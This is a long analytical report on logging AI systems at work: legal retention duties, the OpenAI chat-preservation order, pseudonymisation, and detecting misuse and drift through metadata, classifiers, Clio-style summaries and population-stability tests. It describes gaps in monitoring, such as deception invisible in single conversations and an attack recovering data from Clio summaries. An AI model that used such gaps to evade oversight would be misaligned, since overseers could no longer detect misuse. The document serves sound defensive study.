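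The duty is only to inform, and Article 26(7) doesn't mention logs. An employer could announce the hiring tool without saying that the tool times every review. Article 13 of the GDPR fills much of this gap by requiring the employer to tell people why it collects their data and how long it will keep the data, or how it will decide how long. National law can go further. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. This requirement would normally apply to the staff assistant, which Article 26(7) doesn't cover.

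### The order that stopped OpenAI deleting chats

A court can prevent an organisation from keeping its promise to delete data. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles, and other publishers joined in. They wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence that it reproduced their work. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had deleted.

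OpenAI didn't say whether it would do so without an order. On 13 May 2025, Wang (2025) ordered the company, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on. The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. On 26 June, the district judge, Sidney Stein, refused to narrow the order. He reasoned that some users might delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

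OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as business customers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from these services within 30 days. The order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, and it didn't affect customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stored their prompts or answers. A company choosing a model provider for its staff assistant might therefore ask for such an agreement and keep its own log.

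The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended OpenAI's duty to keep new data as of 26 September, after about four and a half months. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving data from accounts linked to about 90 listed web domains, wherever the users were.

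The dispute then moved to a sample of 20 million chats that the publishers wanted to examine. OpenAI (2025) told the court in November that removing identifying details from so many records was technically complicated and that handing them over early would increase the risk to privacy. It had offered to search for the relevant conversations and hand over only those. Judge Wang ordered it to produce the full sample, and Judge Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

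On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. Their motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026) alleges that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, went on deleting after the May order, replaced millions of chats in the sample, and redacted the rest so heavily that they were "unusable". In an earlier letter, reported by MediaPost, the publishers alleged that the redactions had removed even the addresses of their own websites. Judge Wang asked for a timetable for the replies by 17 July, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows such cases.

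Privacy advocates can cite the order as proof that a stored chat may be kept despite a promise to delete it. But if the allegations are true, the same case shows how deletion and redaction can deprive an opposing party of evidence.

### How long other rules require records to last

| Rule | Records covered | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Logs that a high-risk system generates automatically | Six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
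| California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025 | Applications, and data that an automated system used or produced in employment decisions | Four years |
| California's privacy regulations, in force since January 2026 | Risk assessments, not logs | Five years, or as long as the processing continues if that is longer |
| Swiss Data Protection Ordinance, Article 4 | Who stored, changed, read, disclosed or deleted personal data | One year |

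California's employment rules are designed with discrimination claims in mind. An applicant there generally has three years to file a complaint, so a log deleted after six months would be unavailable for most of that time. A company that recruits in both California and Europe should set the retention period by where the job is located. Keeping every applicant's logs for four years would be simpler but hard to justify to a European regulator.

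The Swiss rule is a privacy law that requires more logging. It applies to private companies that process large amounts of sensitive data or carry out high-risk profiling, if preventive measures can't guarantee data protection. The logs record who handled the data, so that a company can trace a leak. FDPIC (2023), guidance from the Swiss data protection commissioner, says that companies must store these logs separately, give access only to people who check data protection or security, and not use them to monitor staff behaviour. It says the entries should stay quickly searchable for one or two weeks before they move to long-term storage.

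On 24 November 2026 the European Parliament voted to exempt more mid-sized companies from some record-keeping under the GDPR, Pliauškaitė reports in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*. The change is still pending, and it concerns the inventory a company keeps of its data processing, not the logs of its AI systems.

### Ways to keep less personal data

Pseudonyms are a common first step. The logging component replaces the application number with a code, and someone outside the team that reads the logs holds the key that links the two. If it only runs the number through a standard hash function, which always turns the same input into the same code, anyone can recover the number by trying every possibility. There are only 100,000 possible numbers in a format like A-58213, and an ordinary computer can test them all in less than a second. Adding a long secret key to the calculation prevents this as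 long as the key stays secret.

A filter can remove names, account numbers and similar details before a log entry is stored, but filters miss some of them. If one in five of the assistant's 100,000 monthly prompts contains a customer's name and the filter catches 98% of those, 400 prompts a month still go into the log with a name. A filter can also remove too much. In the delivery example, it might delete the old and new addresses, which an investigator would need after the parcel went astray. The software could instead record whether the new address matched the one in the customer's email.

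A company can also keep content for less time than metadata. If an assistant changed the address in a customer record, the company might delete the text of that run after 90 days, by which time someone has usually noticed a missing parcel, and keep the time, account and type of action for a year. After 90 days the log would still show that the address had been changed, but not the address itself.

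Aggregation replaces individual entries with totals, such as the number of overrides per month. Some tools summarise what people use an assistant for without showing anyone the prompts. Totals for small groups can still reveal personal data. If a vacancy attracted one applicant over 60 and the total shows that nobody over 60 was shortlisted, anyone who knows her age can tell that she was rejected. The company can avoid this by publishing totals only for groups of, say, ten or more.

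Keeping logs in separate stores limits what any one person can see. The security team might have access to login records and tool calls, the system owner to scores and errors, and a small oversight team to the recruiter's review times. An investigator can use a shared run number to join the records, but only with permission from the owners of the stores. Separate stores are also a practical way to enforce purpose limitation, because the recruiter's manager would have no account for the store that holds the recruiter's review times.

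### A retention schedule for the hiring tool

The retention period needs a starting point as well as a length. Suppose the tool ranks an applicant on 17 November 2026 and the company rejects her on 20 January 2027. In Germany, she normally has two months from the rejection to make a discrimination claim and another three to go to court, so her deadline to sue could be as late as 20 June. If the company keeps the log entry for six months from the ranking, it deletes the evidence on 17 May, about a month before that deadline. If it counts from the rejection, it keeps the entry until 20 July.

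The schedule below assumes a company that recruits only in Germany. The periods are illustrative.

| Data | Retention period | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking entry: pseudonym, vacancy, score, rank, model version | Six months after the final decision | Delete, keeping only totals |
| CV and the text the tool extracted from it | Six months after the final decision | Delete, including the vendor's copy |
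| Key linking pseudonyms to applicants | Same as the CV | Destroy |
| Overrides: old and new position, reason, recruiter's account | Six months after the final decision | Keep monthly totals by reason |
| Review time for each application | Six months after the entry | Keep a monthly median |
| Changes of model version or settings | As long as the tool is in use, plus one year | Delete |
| Monthly shortlisting rates, for groups of ten or more | Five years | Delete |
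| Anything under a hold | Until the dispute ends | Return to the normal schedule |

The company has to keep the CV as long as the ranking entry, because the entry contains only a pointer to it. The six-month minimum probably applies to review times if the tool records them automatically, though they would otherwise be good candidates for earlier deletion. A company that doesn't want to keep six months of individual timings should have the tool calculate the median without storing the individual times, but it then couldn't examine the review of a particular application.

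If applicants wait two months for a decision on average, the company will hold about 8,000 applications at any time. Under a four-year rule like California's, it would hold about 50,000, and a single break-in could expose all of them.

The schedule wouldn't suit every country. In France, an applicant can bring a discrimination claim up to five years after the discrimination comes to light. A French employer would have good reason to keep the ranking entries and CVs for longer, in an archive that only its lawyers can open.

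### When deletion or disguise fails

The main objection to this view is that deletion can help the organisation more than the person it is supposed to protect. An applicant who suspects that a hiring tool discriminated against her needs her score, her CV as the tool processed it, and the same data for the applicants who did better. A company that wants to hide this evidence could delete it on schedule and present the deletion as good data protection.

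Supporters reply that the company must stop deleting as soon as a complaint arrives. The GDPR allows this, since the right to erasure doesn't apply to data needed for legal claims. Under Article 18, the applicant can also require the company to keep data she needs for a claim, even if it no longer needs the data itself. The hold on deletion should cover all 240 applications for the vacancy, because nobody can tell from her entry alone whether the tool treated others better. It should also cover the recruiter's overrides and the records of the model version.

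A hold works only if the deletion software checks for it. If the vendor runs that software on its own servers, the company needs a contact at the vendor who can stop deletion the same day, and should test this arrangement before a hold is needed. The company should also copy the held data to a separate store that few people can read, and record who ordered the hold and when to review it, so that the dispute doesn't become an excuse to keep the whole log indefinitely.

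People can also keep their own evidence, as Jake Moffatt did with his screenshot of Air Canada's chatbot. The company could state the deletion date in each rejection and let the applicant download her score, her rank and the text the tool extracted from her CV. She wouldn't have the other applicants' data, but she would have a basis for a complaint and know how long she had to make it.

Pseudonyms have a different weakness, because free text often identifies its author. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of their names. Within days, reporters at The New York Times had traced user 4417749, a 62-year-old woman in Georgia, through searches that mentioned her town and people with her surname. A CV is even easier to trace, because the employers, dates and qualifications it lists usually fit only one person, whom colleagues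 could recognise without seeing a name.

A company should therefore treat pseudonymised CVs and prompts as personal data, with the same deletion dates and access limits as the originals. Pseudonyms still have some use. They hide names from engineers who don't need them to check for errors, and they make a stolen list of scores less useful to someone without the key. They protect people much better in a record of scores and ranks than in a two-page career history.

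A hold can't help someone who complains too late. If the rejected applicant learns in the ninth month that the company hired only men for the role, her entry and CV will be gone. The monthly shortlisting rates will remain and may reveal a pattern, but they can't show why the tool placed her 31st.

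## How well logs reveal misuse

In a typical month, a few of the staff assistant's 100,000 prompts will break the company's rules. An employee might paste in a payroll file, or ask for help with a message that amounts to a threat. People who want full reconstruction would store every prompt so the company can search for these cases. Privacy advocates would have the company monitor accounts and totals but not the text. The two groups disagree partly about values and partly about the factual question of how much content an organisation has to read to find misuse.

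### Five kinds of misuse

The AI Act's term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers use outside a system's intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour. A deployer has to look for more kinds of misuse than this, because it also has to protect its accounts and secrets.

| Misuse | Example | What metadata can show | What needs content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use outside the intended purpose | A manager asks the staff assistant to rank job applicants | Many attachments from an account outside personnel | That the files were CVs and the request was for a ranking |
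| Use by unauthorised people | Someone logs in with a former employee's account | Activity on a closed account, or from an unfamiliar device or country | Usually nothing |
| Confidential data in prompts | An employee pastes in the payroll | Length of the prompt; the label on an attached file | Whether typed or pasted text is confidential |
| Harmful requests | An employee asks for a threatening message to a colleague | Almost nothing | The request, and whether the assistant complied |
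| Unapproved tools | An engineer gives source code to a chatbot through a personal account | Nothing in the assistant's log; perhaps a visit in the network records | What the engineer uploaded |

Metadata shows who used a system more reliably than what they used it for. If a coordinator opens a colleague's application in the hiring tool, the access record is enough reason to ask why. But a harmful prompt looks the same in metadata as any other prompt of the same length.

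The content of a prompt doesn't always show whether a request is misuse. A request for a convincing fake invoice could come from a fraudster or from the employee who runs the company's fraud training. To tell them apart, a reviewer needs to know the user's job, which is in the personnel records, not the prompt.

The list leaves out actions that an agent takes without anyone asking for them, since the person at the keyboard did nothing wrong.

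### Unapproved tools leave no entry

Employees use AI far more than they did a year ago, and much of that use is outside their employers' systems. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which announces the telecoms company's yearly study of data breaches, reports that 45% of employees use AI frequently, up from 15% a year earlier. The figures are from 2025. The announcement's summary presents the 45% as use of unapproved "shadow AI", but that seems to be a mistake, because the full study counts regular users "authorized or not", according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI continues to expose company IP* (2026).

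The study also found that 67% of users reached AI services from work devices through non-corporate accounts, a figure that better indicates what company logs miss. They submitted source code more often than any other type of data.

Surveys give somewhat lower figures. A Lenovo survey of 6,000 people at large organisations in 12 countries found that between a fifth and a third of employees use AI outside their IT department's control (Help Net Security, *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*, 2026). The fieldwork took place in December 2025 and January 2026, according to HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* (2026). Butler's *Shadow AI in government* (2026) reports that 27% of government professionals use tools their organisation hasn't approved. People may be reluctant to admit this in a survey, so the true figures could be higher.

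The staff assistant's log contains none of this activity, but unusually low use may hint at it. If the sales team sends 4,000 prompts a month and a marketing team of the same size sends 200, the marketing team may be using another tool. It may also have less need for an assistant, so the sensible next step is to ask the team.

Other security systems catch some misuse. Network records can show that a work laptop sent a large file to a chatbot's website, and data loss prevention software can check the file's contents. In summer 2025, the acting head of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT and set off several automated warnings, according to a Politico article in AI Incident Database's *CISA Acting Director Reportedly Uploaded Sensitive Government Documents to Public ChatGPT Instance* (2026).

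A warning about an upload doesn't show whether the user had permission. CISA said its acting director had used ChatGPT under a temporary exception, most recently in mid-July. That date conflicts with those other officials had given, according to IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal* (2026). An employer that allows exceptions should therefore keep a dated list of who has one and what it covers.

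### Rules on volume, time and account

The simplest way to look for misuse in a log is to write rules that use only metadata. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees who each send an average of 100 prompts a month, or about five per working day. A rule could flag any account that sends more than 200 prompts in a day, or one that is active at 3 a.m. for the first time. Such rules cost almost nothing to run and are easy to explain to staff.

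Logs work best against stolen credentials. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes intruders who stole an API key, a password that lets software call a model. They used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another case, a political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The activity appeared under the name of each key's legitimate owner. An owner who knows how much traffic a key should carry, and at what hours, is probably better placed than the provider to notice unusual use.

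The same rules would also flag an analyst working late before a deadline, and they would miss an employee who pastes the payroll into an AI system once during working hours. Comparing each account's activity with its own history and with that of people in similar jobs removes some false alarms, but it doesn't help detect the pasted payroll.

### Classifiers on prompts and outputs

To find salary data in the logs, software has to examine the text. A classifier is a model that scores how likely each prompt or answer is to belong to a category, such as "contains salary data". It alerts the company when the score passes a threshold the company has set. A lower threshold catches more misuse but raises more false alarms. The company should check answers as well as prompts, because a harmful request that the assistant fulfilled is more urgent than one it refused.

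A classifier can check prompts as they pass through, and the company can then store only those the classifier flags. The company may therefore be able to find misuse in content without keeping all of it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published evidence of how such classifiers go wrong. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) grouped a sample of Claude conversations by topic, then compared how often the company's safety classifiers flagged each group with a second model's rating of how worrying the group was. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers wrongly flagged requests for the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters and for help with CVs and job applications, the latter possibly because they contain so many personal details. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only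 31% of a group of unrestricted role-play conversations on sensitive themes.

Tamkin and colleagues treated the second model's ratings as correct, so any errors that model shared with the classifiers would not appear in the comparison. The false alarms about CVs suggest that, at the company with the staff assistant, the personnel department's ordinary work could produce a large share of the alerts.

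Some misuse can't be detected by reading single conversations, however carefully. In April 2026, Anthropic found a network of more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented characters and talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The apps advertised these characters as real people. The instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". An investigator had to connect accounts, payments and app designs to see it.

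Intent is similarly hard to detect. In two cases involving toxins, Anthropic concluded that a classifier could not reliably distinguish medical research from harmful work. It now argues that safe access to advanced biology will require information about the user and their institution, as well as some retained data. An employer already knows who its users are and what they do.

### Summaries that show patterns instead of people

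A third method groups similar conversations so that an analyst can see what people use a system for without reading what any of them wrote. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described publicly in December 2024, became the best-known example. It works in five steps:

1. A model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out personal details.
2. Another model turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together.
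3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups. It assigns each one to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
4. The software discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts, and a model writes a title and summary for each of the rest.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group that still contains private information.

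Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics they knew, and it put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final groups. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so processing a month of the staff assistant's prompts would cost no more than that, even if every prompt were a separate conversation.

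Analysing conversations together can reveal misuse that no single conversation shows. Anthropic's Clio system found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No conversation broke the rules on its own, but the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed them.

However, when Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts. Clio's reported privacy results therefore don't apply to the searches Anthropic used to catch the spammers.

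Clio is also of little use for detecting rare events. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it can't find a single case of extreme misuse, because it only detects patterns across many conversations. If one prompt out of 100,000 contains the payroll, Clio will probably put that prompt in a large group called something like "help with spreadsheets".

Later work has tested the privacy side. *Urania* (2025) introduced what it describes as the first system for summarising conversations with differential privacy, a formal guarantee. Take two collections of conversations, D and D′, that differ in a single conversation. For any set of possible reports S, the summarising method M must satisfy:

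P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Because ε and δ are small, adding or removing one conversation hardly changes the probability of any report. With ε = 0.1 and δ close to zero, a probability can rise by only about 11%. This protects the employee who asked about sick leave, but it also means the report can't reliably reveal the one employee who pasted in the payroll.

Clio has no formal privacy guarantee. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz attacked a local copy of it containing invented medical conversations in *CLIOPATRA* (2026). They recovered the patient's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and their answers were almost always right. The attack succeeded less often in larger collections of conversations. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and is exploring further protections, but Annamalai and colleagues doubt that these will be enough without a formal guarantee.

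In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported on a trial in which three outside research groups each used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only categories and percentages. A privacy audit by Imperial College London identified no users, though Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't cover attackers like the one in their test.

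The trial also showed that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. A company that relied on summaries could see a category called "help with job applications" and never learn that it included conversations in which managers ranked applicants.

### How AI companies found their 2026 cases

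Case reports give some idea of where detection starts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. The September 2026 report explains how Anthropic found each of nine influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion:

| How Anthropic found the operation | Cases |
|---|---|
| Investigations by its own staff | 5 |
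| Internal detection systems | 2 |
| Tips from outside | 2 |

One tip came from a group that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner, and the other from OpenAI. The categories overlap, since something has to prompt each investigation, and Anthropic gives few details of what first drew its investigators' attention. A detection can also prompt a wider investigation. In May 2026, a biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more transmissible. Investigators then looked further and found a platform that served dozens of researchers from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its models.

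OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers rarely use only one platform and sometimes use several AI models, so one provider's logs may contain only part of an operation.

Anthropic chose these nine cases because they were notable, so they can't show how well any method works, and nobody knows how many operations Anthropic missed. Its investigators also deal with strangers, some of whom work for governments, while an employer is more likely to face a careless employee. Tips are still relevant to deciding which content to log, because they usually arrive after the event. A company that stored only the prompts its classifier flagged may have nothing to check a tip against.

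### Why most alerts are false

Misuse is rare, and this makes even a good classifier look bad. Suppose that 100 of the assistant's 100,000 monthly prompts are misuse. The classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900. It then raises 95 true alerts and 999 false ones. The share of alerts that are real is:

95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 8.7%

About ten in every eleven alerts therefore concern an employee who did nothing wrong. For half of the alerts to point to actual misuse, the classifier would have to flag fewer than one harmless prompt in 1,000, about a tenth of the rate in the example.

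The usual remedy is to have a larger model or a person review each flagged prompt more carefully. Suppose this second stage confirms 90% of the true alerts and dismisses 95% of the false ones.

| Stage | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are real | Misuse missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 95 | 999 | 9% | 5 |
| After a second review | 86 | 50 | 63% | 14 |
| After a second review that repeats 300 of the classifier's mistakes | 86 | 335 | 20% | 14 |

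If the second stage is a model and a person spends two minutes on each remaining alert, the human work falls from about 36 hours a month to less than five, but the process misses nine more cases. These error rates are assumptions, and a real company would have to measure its own.

The last row matters because two models can easily make the same mistake. If the classifier flags 300 harmless prompts about CVs because they contain personal details, a second model that flags such details just as readily won't clear them. A reviewer who knows which employees work in recruitment would clear most of the prompts at once.

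Metadata can also serve as the second stage. If five employees each wrote 20 of the 100 bad prompts, each would have about 20 alerts. An ordinary employee gets about one false alert a month, so if false alerts fall at random, about four innocent employees will have five or more. By reading the prompts only of employees with at least five alerts, the company would examine about nine people, five of them offenders. In practice, false alerts don't fall at random, so recruiters would probably be over-represented. The rule would also miss someone who pastes in the payroll once.

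### What would settle how much content is needed

No published study appears to compare these approaches on the same prompts. A useful one would run three set-ups side by side for several months: rules on metadata alone, a classifier that stores only what it flags, and a full store of prompts that investigators can search. For each kind of misuse, it would count the cases found, the days it took to find them, and the harmless prompts that a person had to open.

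Misuse that all three set-ups missed is hard to count. In the base-rate example, the classifier leaves 98,906 prompts unflagged. If a reviewer read 3,000 of these at random and found no misuse, the true rate among all the unflagged prompts could still be as high as one in 1,000. (When a sample contains no cases, the upper 95% limit is roughly three divided by the sample size.) At that rate, the classifier would have missed up to 99 cases, more than it caught.

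Planted test prompts are more efficient. If the classifier catches 190 out of 200, its true catch rate for prompts like those is probably between 91% and 97%. The tests cover only the misuse their writers thought of, so the study should also follow up every case discovered through a tip, a complaint or a confession.

For each of those cases, the investigators should record which piece of evidence resolved it. If access records and flagged prompts were nearly always enough, the company would have little reason to store the rest. If cases were often resolved by an old prompt that no classifier had flagged, the investigators could also record the prompt's age, which would help the company decide how long to keep prompts.

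## How well logs reveal drift and falling performance

The hiring tool can get worse even if nobody misuses it. A model trained on applications from 2024 may rank applicants badly in 2027 because they come through different job sites or the jobs have changed. Engineers call this drift. A log can often show within weeks that something has changed, but it is much harder to tell from the log whether the rankings have become less accurate, because each entry records the tool's answer but not the correct one.

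### Changes in the inputs, the correct answers and the model

| What changes | Example | Fields that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs (covariate shift) | A new job site brings in many school leavers | Years of experience, language, file format and source of each application |
| The relation between inputs and correct answers (concept drift) | The warehouse buys automated equipment, so forklift experience no longer predicts a good hire | Scores joined to later evidence: overrides with reasons, hand-checked rankings, probation results |
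| The model | The vendor replaces the language model inside the tool | Model version, settings and instructions; scores for a fixed set of test CVs |

Concept drift is the hardest kind of drift to see. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) defines it as a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes while the distribution of inputs stays the same. A CV-screening tool, for example, would receive the same kinds of CV and give them the same scores as before, so its log would look normal.

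Inputs can also appear to change because the way of measuring them has changed. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare organisation, uses a model with 48 inputs to predict which patients will need hospital care. In mid-2023 its monitoring detected a shift in the results of one blood test. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) reports that investigators traced the shift to a new testing kit that laboratories had adopted in March. If the log had recorded the type of kit, they could have found the cause much sooner.

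Changing one model can also change the inputs of another. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital where one system estimates each patient's surgical risk and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. A routine update to the first system can make the second less reliable, even though nobody has changed the second. The hospital would need to log the first system's version with each alarm.

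### The population stability index

Banks have a long-standing version of this problem, because they lend on the strength of a credit score long before they know who will repay. They therefore compare today's applicants with the people on whose data they built the score. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe the population stability index (PSI) as the most widely used measure. It divides people into bins and compares the share in each bin with the share expected:

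PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

Suppose the vendor tested the hiring tool on applicants who fell equally into four bands of work experience. In November the tool receives 1,000 applications, with more experienced people among them:

| Years of experience | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual/expected) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 | 25% | 15% | −0.10 | −0.511 | 0.051 |
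| 3 to 6 | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| 7 to 12 | 25% | 30% | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| Over 12 | 25% | 35% | 0.10 | 0.336 | 0.034 |

The contributions add up to about 0.105. The index would be the same if the four shares were in reverse order, from 35% down to 15%, so the company should log each share as well as the total.

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small or moderate change, and above 0.25 a substantial one. The November figure only just reaches the middle band. But these limits are conventions. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, sets the threshold for significant change at 0.2, so it would count an index of 0.22 as significant, while the common rule would count it as small or moderate.

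The limits are also the same however many applications there are. With 1,000 applications and four bands, the index would exceed 0.008 by chance only about one month in twenty, so 0.105 is a real change. With 50 applications, it would exceed 0.1 by chance about one month in six. Using more bands makes these false alarms more likely. The index also becomes infinite if a band that used to contain people is empty.

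The index can stay low despite a serious fault. For example, the job site that drops the end dates of past jobs might supply a tenth of all applicants. If those applicants were spread evenly across the four bands before the fault and all fall in the lowest band after it, the overall shares become 32.5%, 22.5%, 22.5% and 22.5%, and the index is only 0.028. To see how sharply that site's applicants had shifted, the company would have to calculate the index separately for each job site, which it can do only if the log records where each application came from.

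### Why large samples set off statistical tests

A company can use a statistical test instead of a fixed limit. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test adds up the actual and expected shares from the lowest band upwards and finds the largest gap between the two running totals. In the November example, the actual totals are 15%, 35%, 65% and 100%, against an expected 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, so the largest gap is 15 percentage points. The test then calculates how often chance would produce a gap at least that large if nothing had changed.

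With enough data, the test flags trivial changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of 100,000 bank customers, 50% of them men when the bank built its model and 50.5% at the next review. The probability of a gap that large arising by chance is 0.15%, so the test rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable. The staff assistant handles 100,000 prompts a month, so a test like this could raise an alarm almost every month. With only 1,000 applications, chance would produce a half-point gap about three times in four, so the test would not flag it.

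Testing more inputs for drift produces more false alarms. A company that tests 40 inputs every month at the usual 5% significance level should expect about two false alarms a month even if nothing changes.

du Pisanie and colleagues propose a measure based on effect size, which doesn't depend on the number of records. It gives 0.01 for the bank customers and about 0.17 for the November applicants, against a suggested limit of 0.1. They chose that limit on the basis of simulated examples, so it is a convention too. It would also miss the job site with the missing end dates, which scores 0.09. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would catch that fault in a month of 1,000 applications.

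The company therefore has to decide which changes matter before it chooses a statistic. It can then set a limit for that statistic by simulating a few faults it would want to know about, such as one job site sending damaged files, and checking what value each fault produces.

### When the inputs change but accuracy doesn't

An alarm about inputs doesn't necessarily mean the system has become less accurate. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested this with a model that looks for tumours in images of tissue. They used images from three hospitals as a reference, then ran the unchanged model on images from two others, which used different scanners. For each of these two hospitals, they drew 20 batches of 5,000 images and measured their shift from the reference images in four ways.

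All four measures detected a large shift at both hospitals. On two of them it was about 25 times the normal variation within the reference images. Guan and Zhou measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen tumour image above a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC fell severely at one hospital, by about 0.25. At the other it rose by 0.03 to 0.05, even though one measure showed a shift there about twice as large as at the first.

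At Clalit too, the alarm was correct but the damage was small. Researchers reran the model with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, the uncorrected values would have moved the estimated risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one point for about 1%. Noori and colleagues point out that the same shift in a more important input could have done more harm.

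A measurable loss of accuracy may make little practical difference. *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* followed several models and found strong evidence that all of them got worse between January 2017 and March 2019. For the best model, the loss of benefit to patients remained clinically insignificant even when the researchers projected the trend to 2030, but a neural network in the same comparison declined enough to matter.

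The company should still monitor inputs as well as accuracy. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* argues that performance figures alone will usually miss a shift in inputs unless the model is much worse at some categories than at others. The hiring tool might do equally well this month with a few more applicants from abroad, then badly once they make up half the total. Monitoring inputs can alert the company to the change early, while it still has time to check the tool.

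Guan and Zhou also tested a confidence index that can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. It is twice the average distance between 0.5 and the probability the model gives to a tumour, so it is higher when the model is more confident. A probability of 0.8 contributes 0.6, and a probability of 0.47 contributes 0.06. The index fell by 0.05 to 0.06 in every batch from the hospital where accuracy collapsed, and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the other hospital.

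This is promising, but the 40 batches came from only two hospitals, so they are closer to two tests than 40. The measure also can't detect pure concept drift. If forklift experience stops being useful, the hiring tool will keep giving high scores to forklift drivers with the same confidence as before.

### Correct answers that arrive late or never

An organisation can measure a model's accuracy directly only once it knows the right answers. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a typical bank that must wait 12 months to learn whether borrowers default. A model that predicts death within six months has a similar delay, according to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, and in other cases someone has to label the data by hand at considerable cost. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) therefore describes direct performance checks as better suited to periodic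 audits than to real-time monitoring.

In hiring, the company never learns how most applicants would have performed. It fills about 50 jobs a year, with 240 applicants for each, so it sees the work of only 50 of its 12,000 applicants. Nearly all of those 50 will have ranked near the top. If the tool wrongly ranks a good applicant 180th, the company doesn't hire her and so never discovers the mistake.

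The company can use overrides as a substitute. The override rate is hard to interpret on its own, but a sudden change in it is more informative. If a recruiter's rate rises from 1% to 4% within a month, something about the tool, the applicants or the recruiter has changed.

People's reactions can also be wrong. In a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City, Noori and colleagues logged a model's warnings that tetanus patients were about to get worse, along with clinicians' responses. Of the 33 alerts they examined for one patient, clinicians confirmed eight at the time. Clinicians dismissed or were unsure about five others that came within six hours of the patient becoming severely ill. A drift monitor that treated every unconfirmed alert as an error would have counted those five against the model.

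Complaints are another substitute, though a late and incomplete one. For the staff assistant, the company could also count how often employees correct an answer or undo an action.

The best substitute is a random sample that someone checks by hand, but the sample of 240 applications a year is small, at only 20 a month. If the share of clearly wrong rankings doubled from 5% to 10%, the reviewer would find about two errors a month instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, the company would need to check about 435 applications before it and 435 after. At 20 a month, that would take more than three and a half years.

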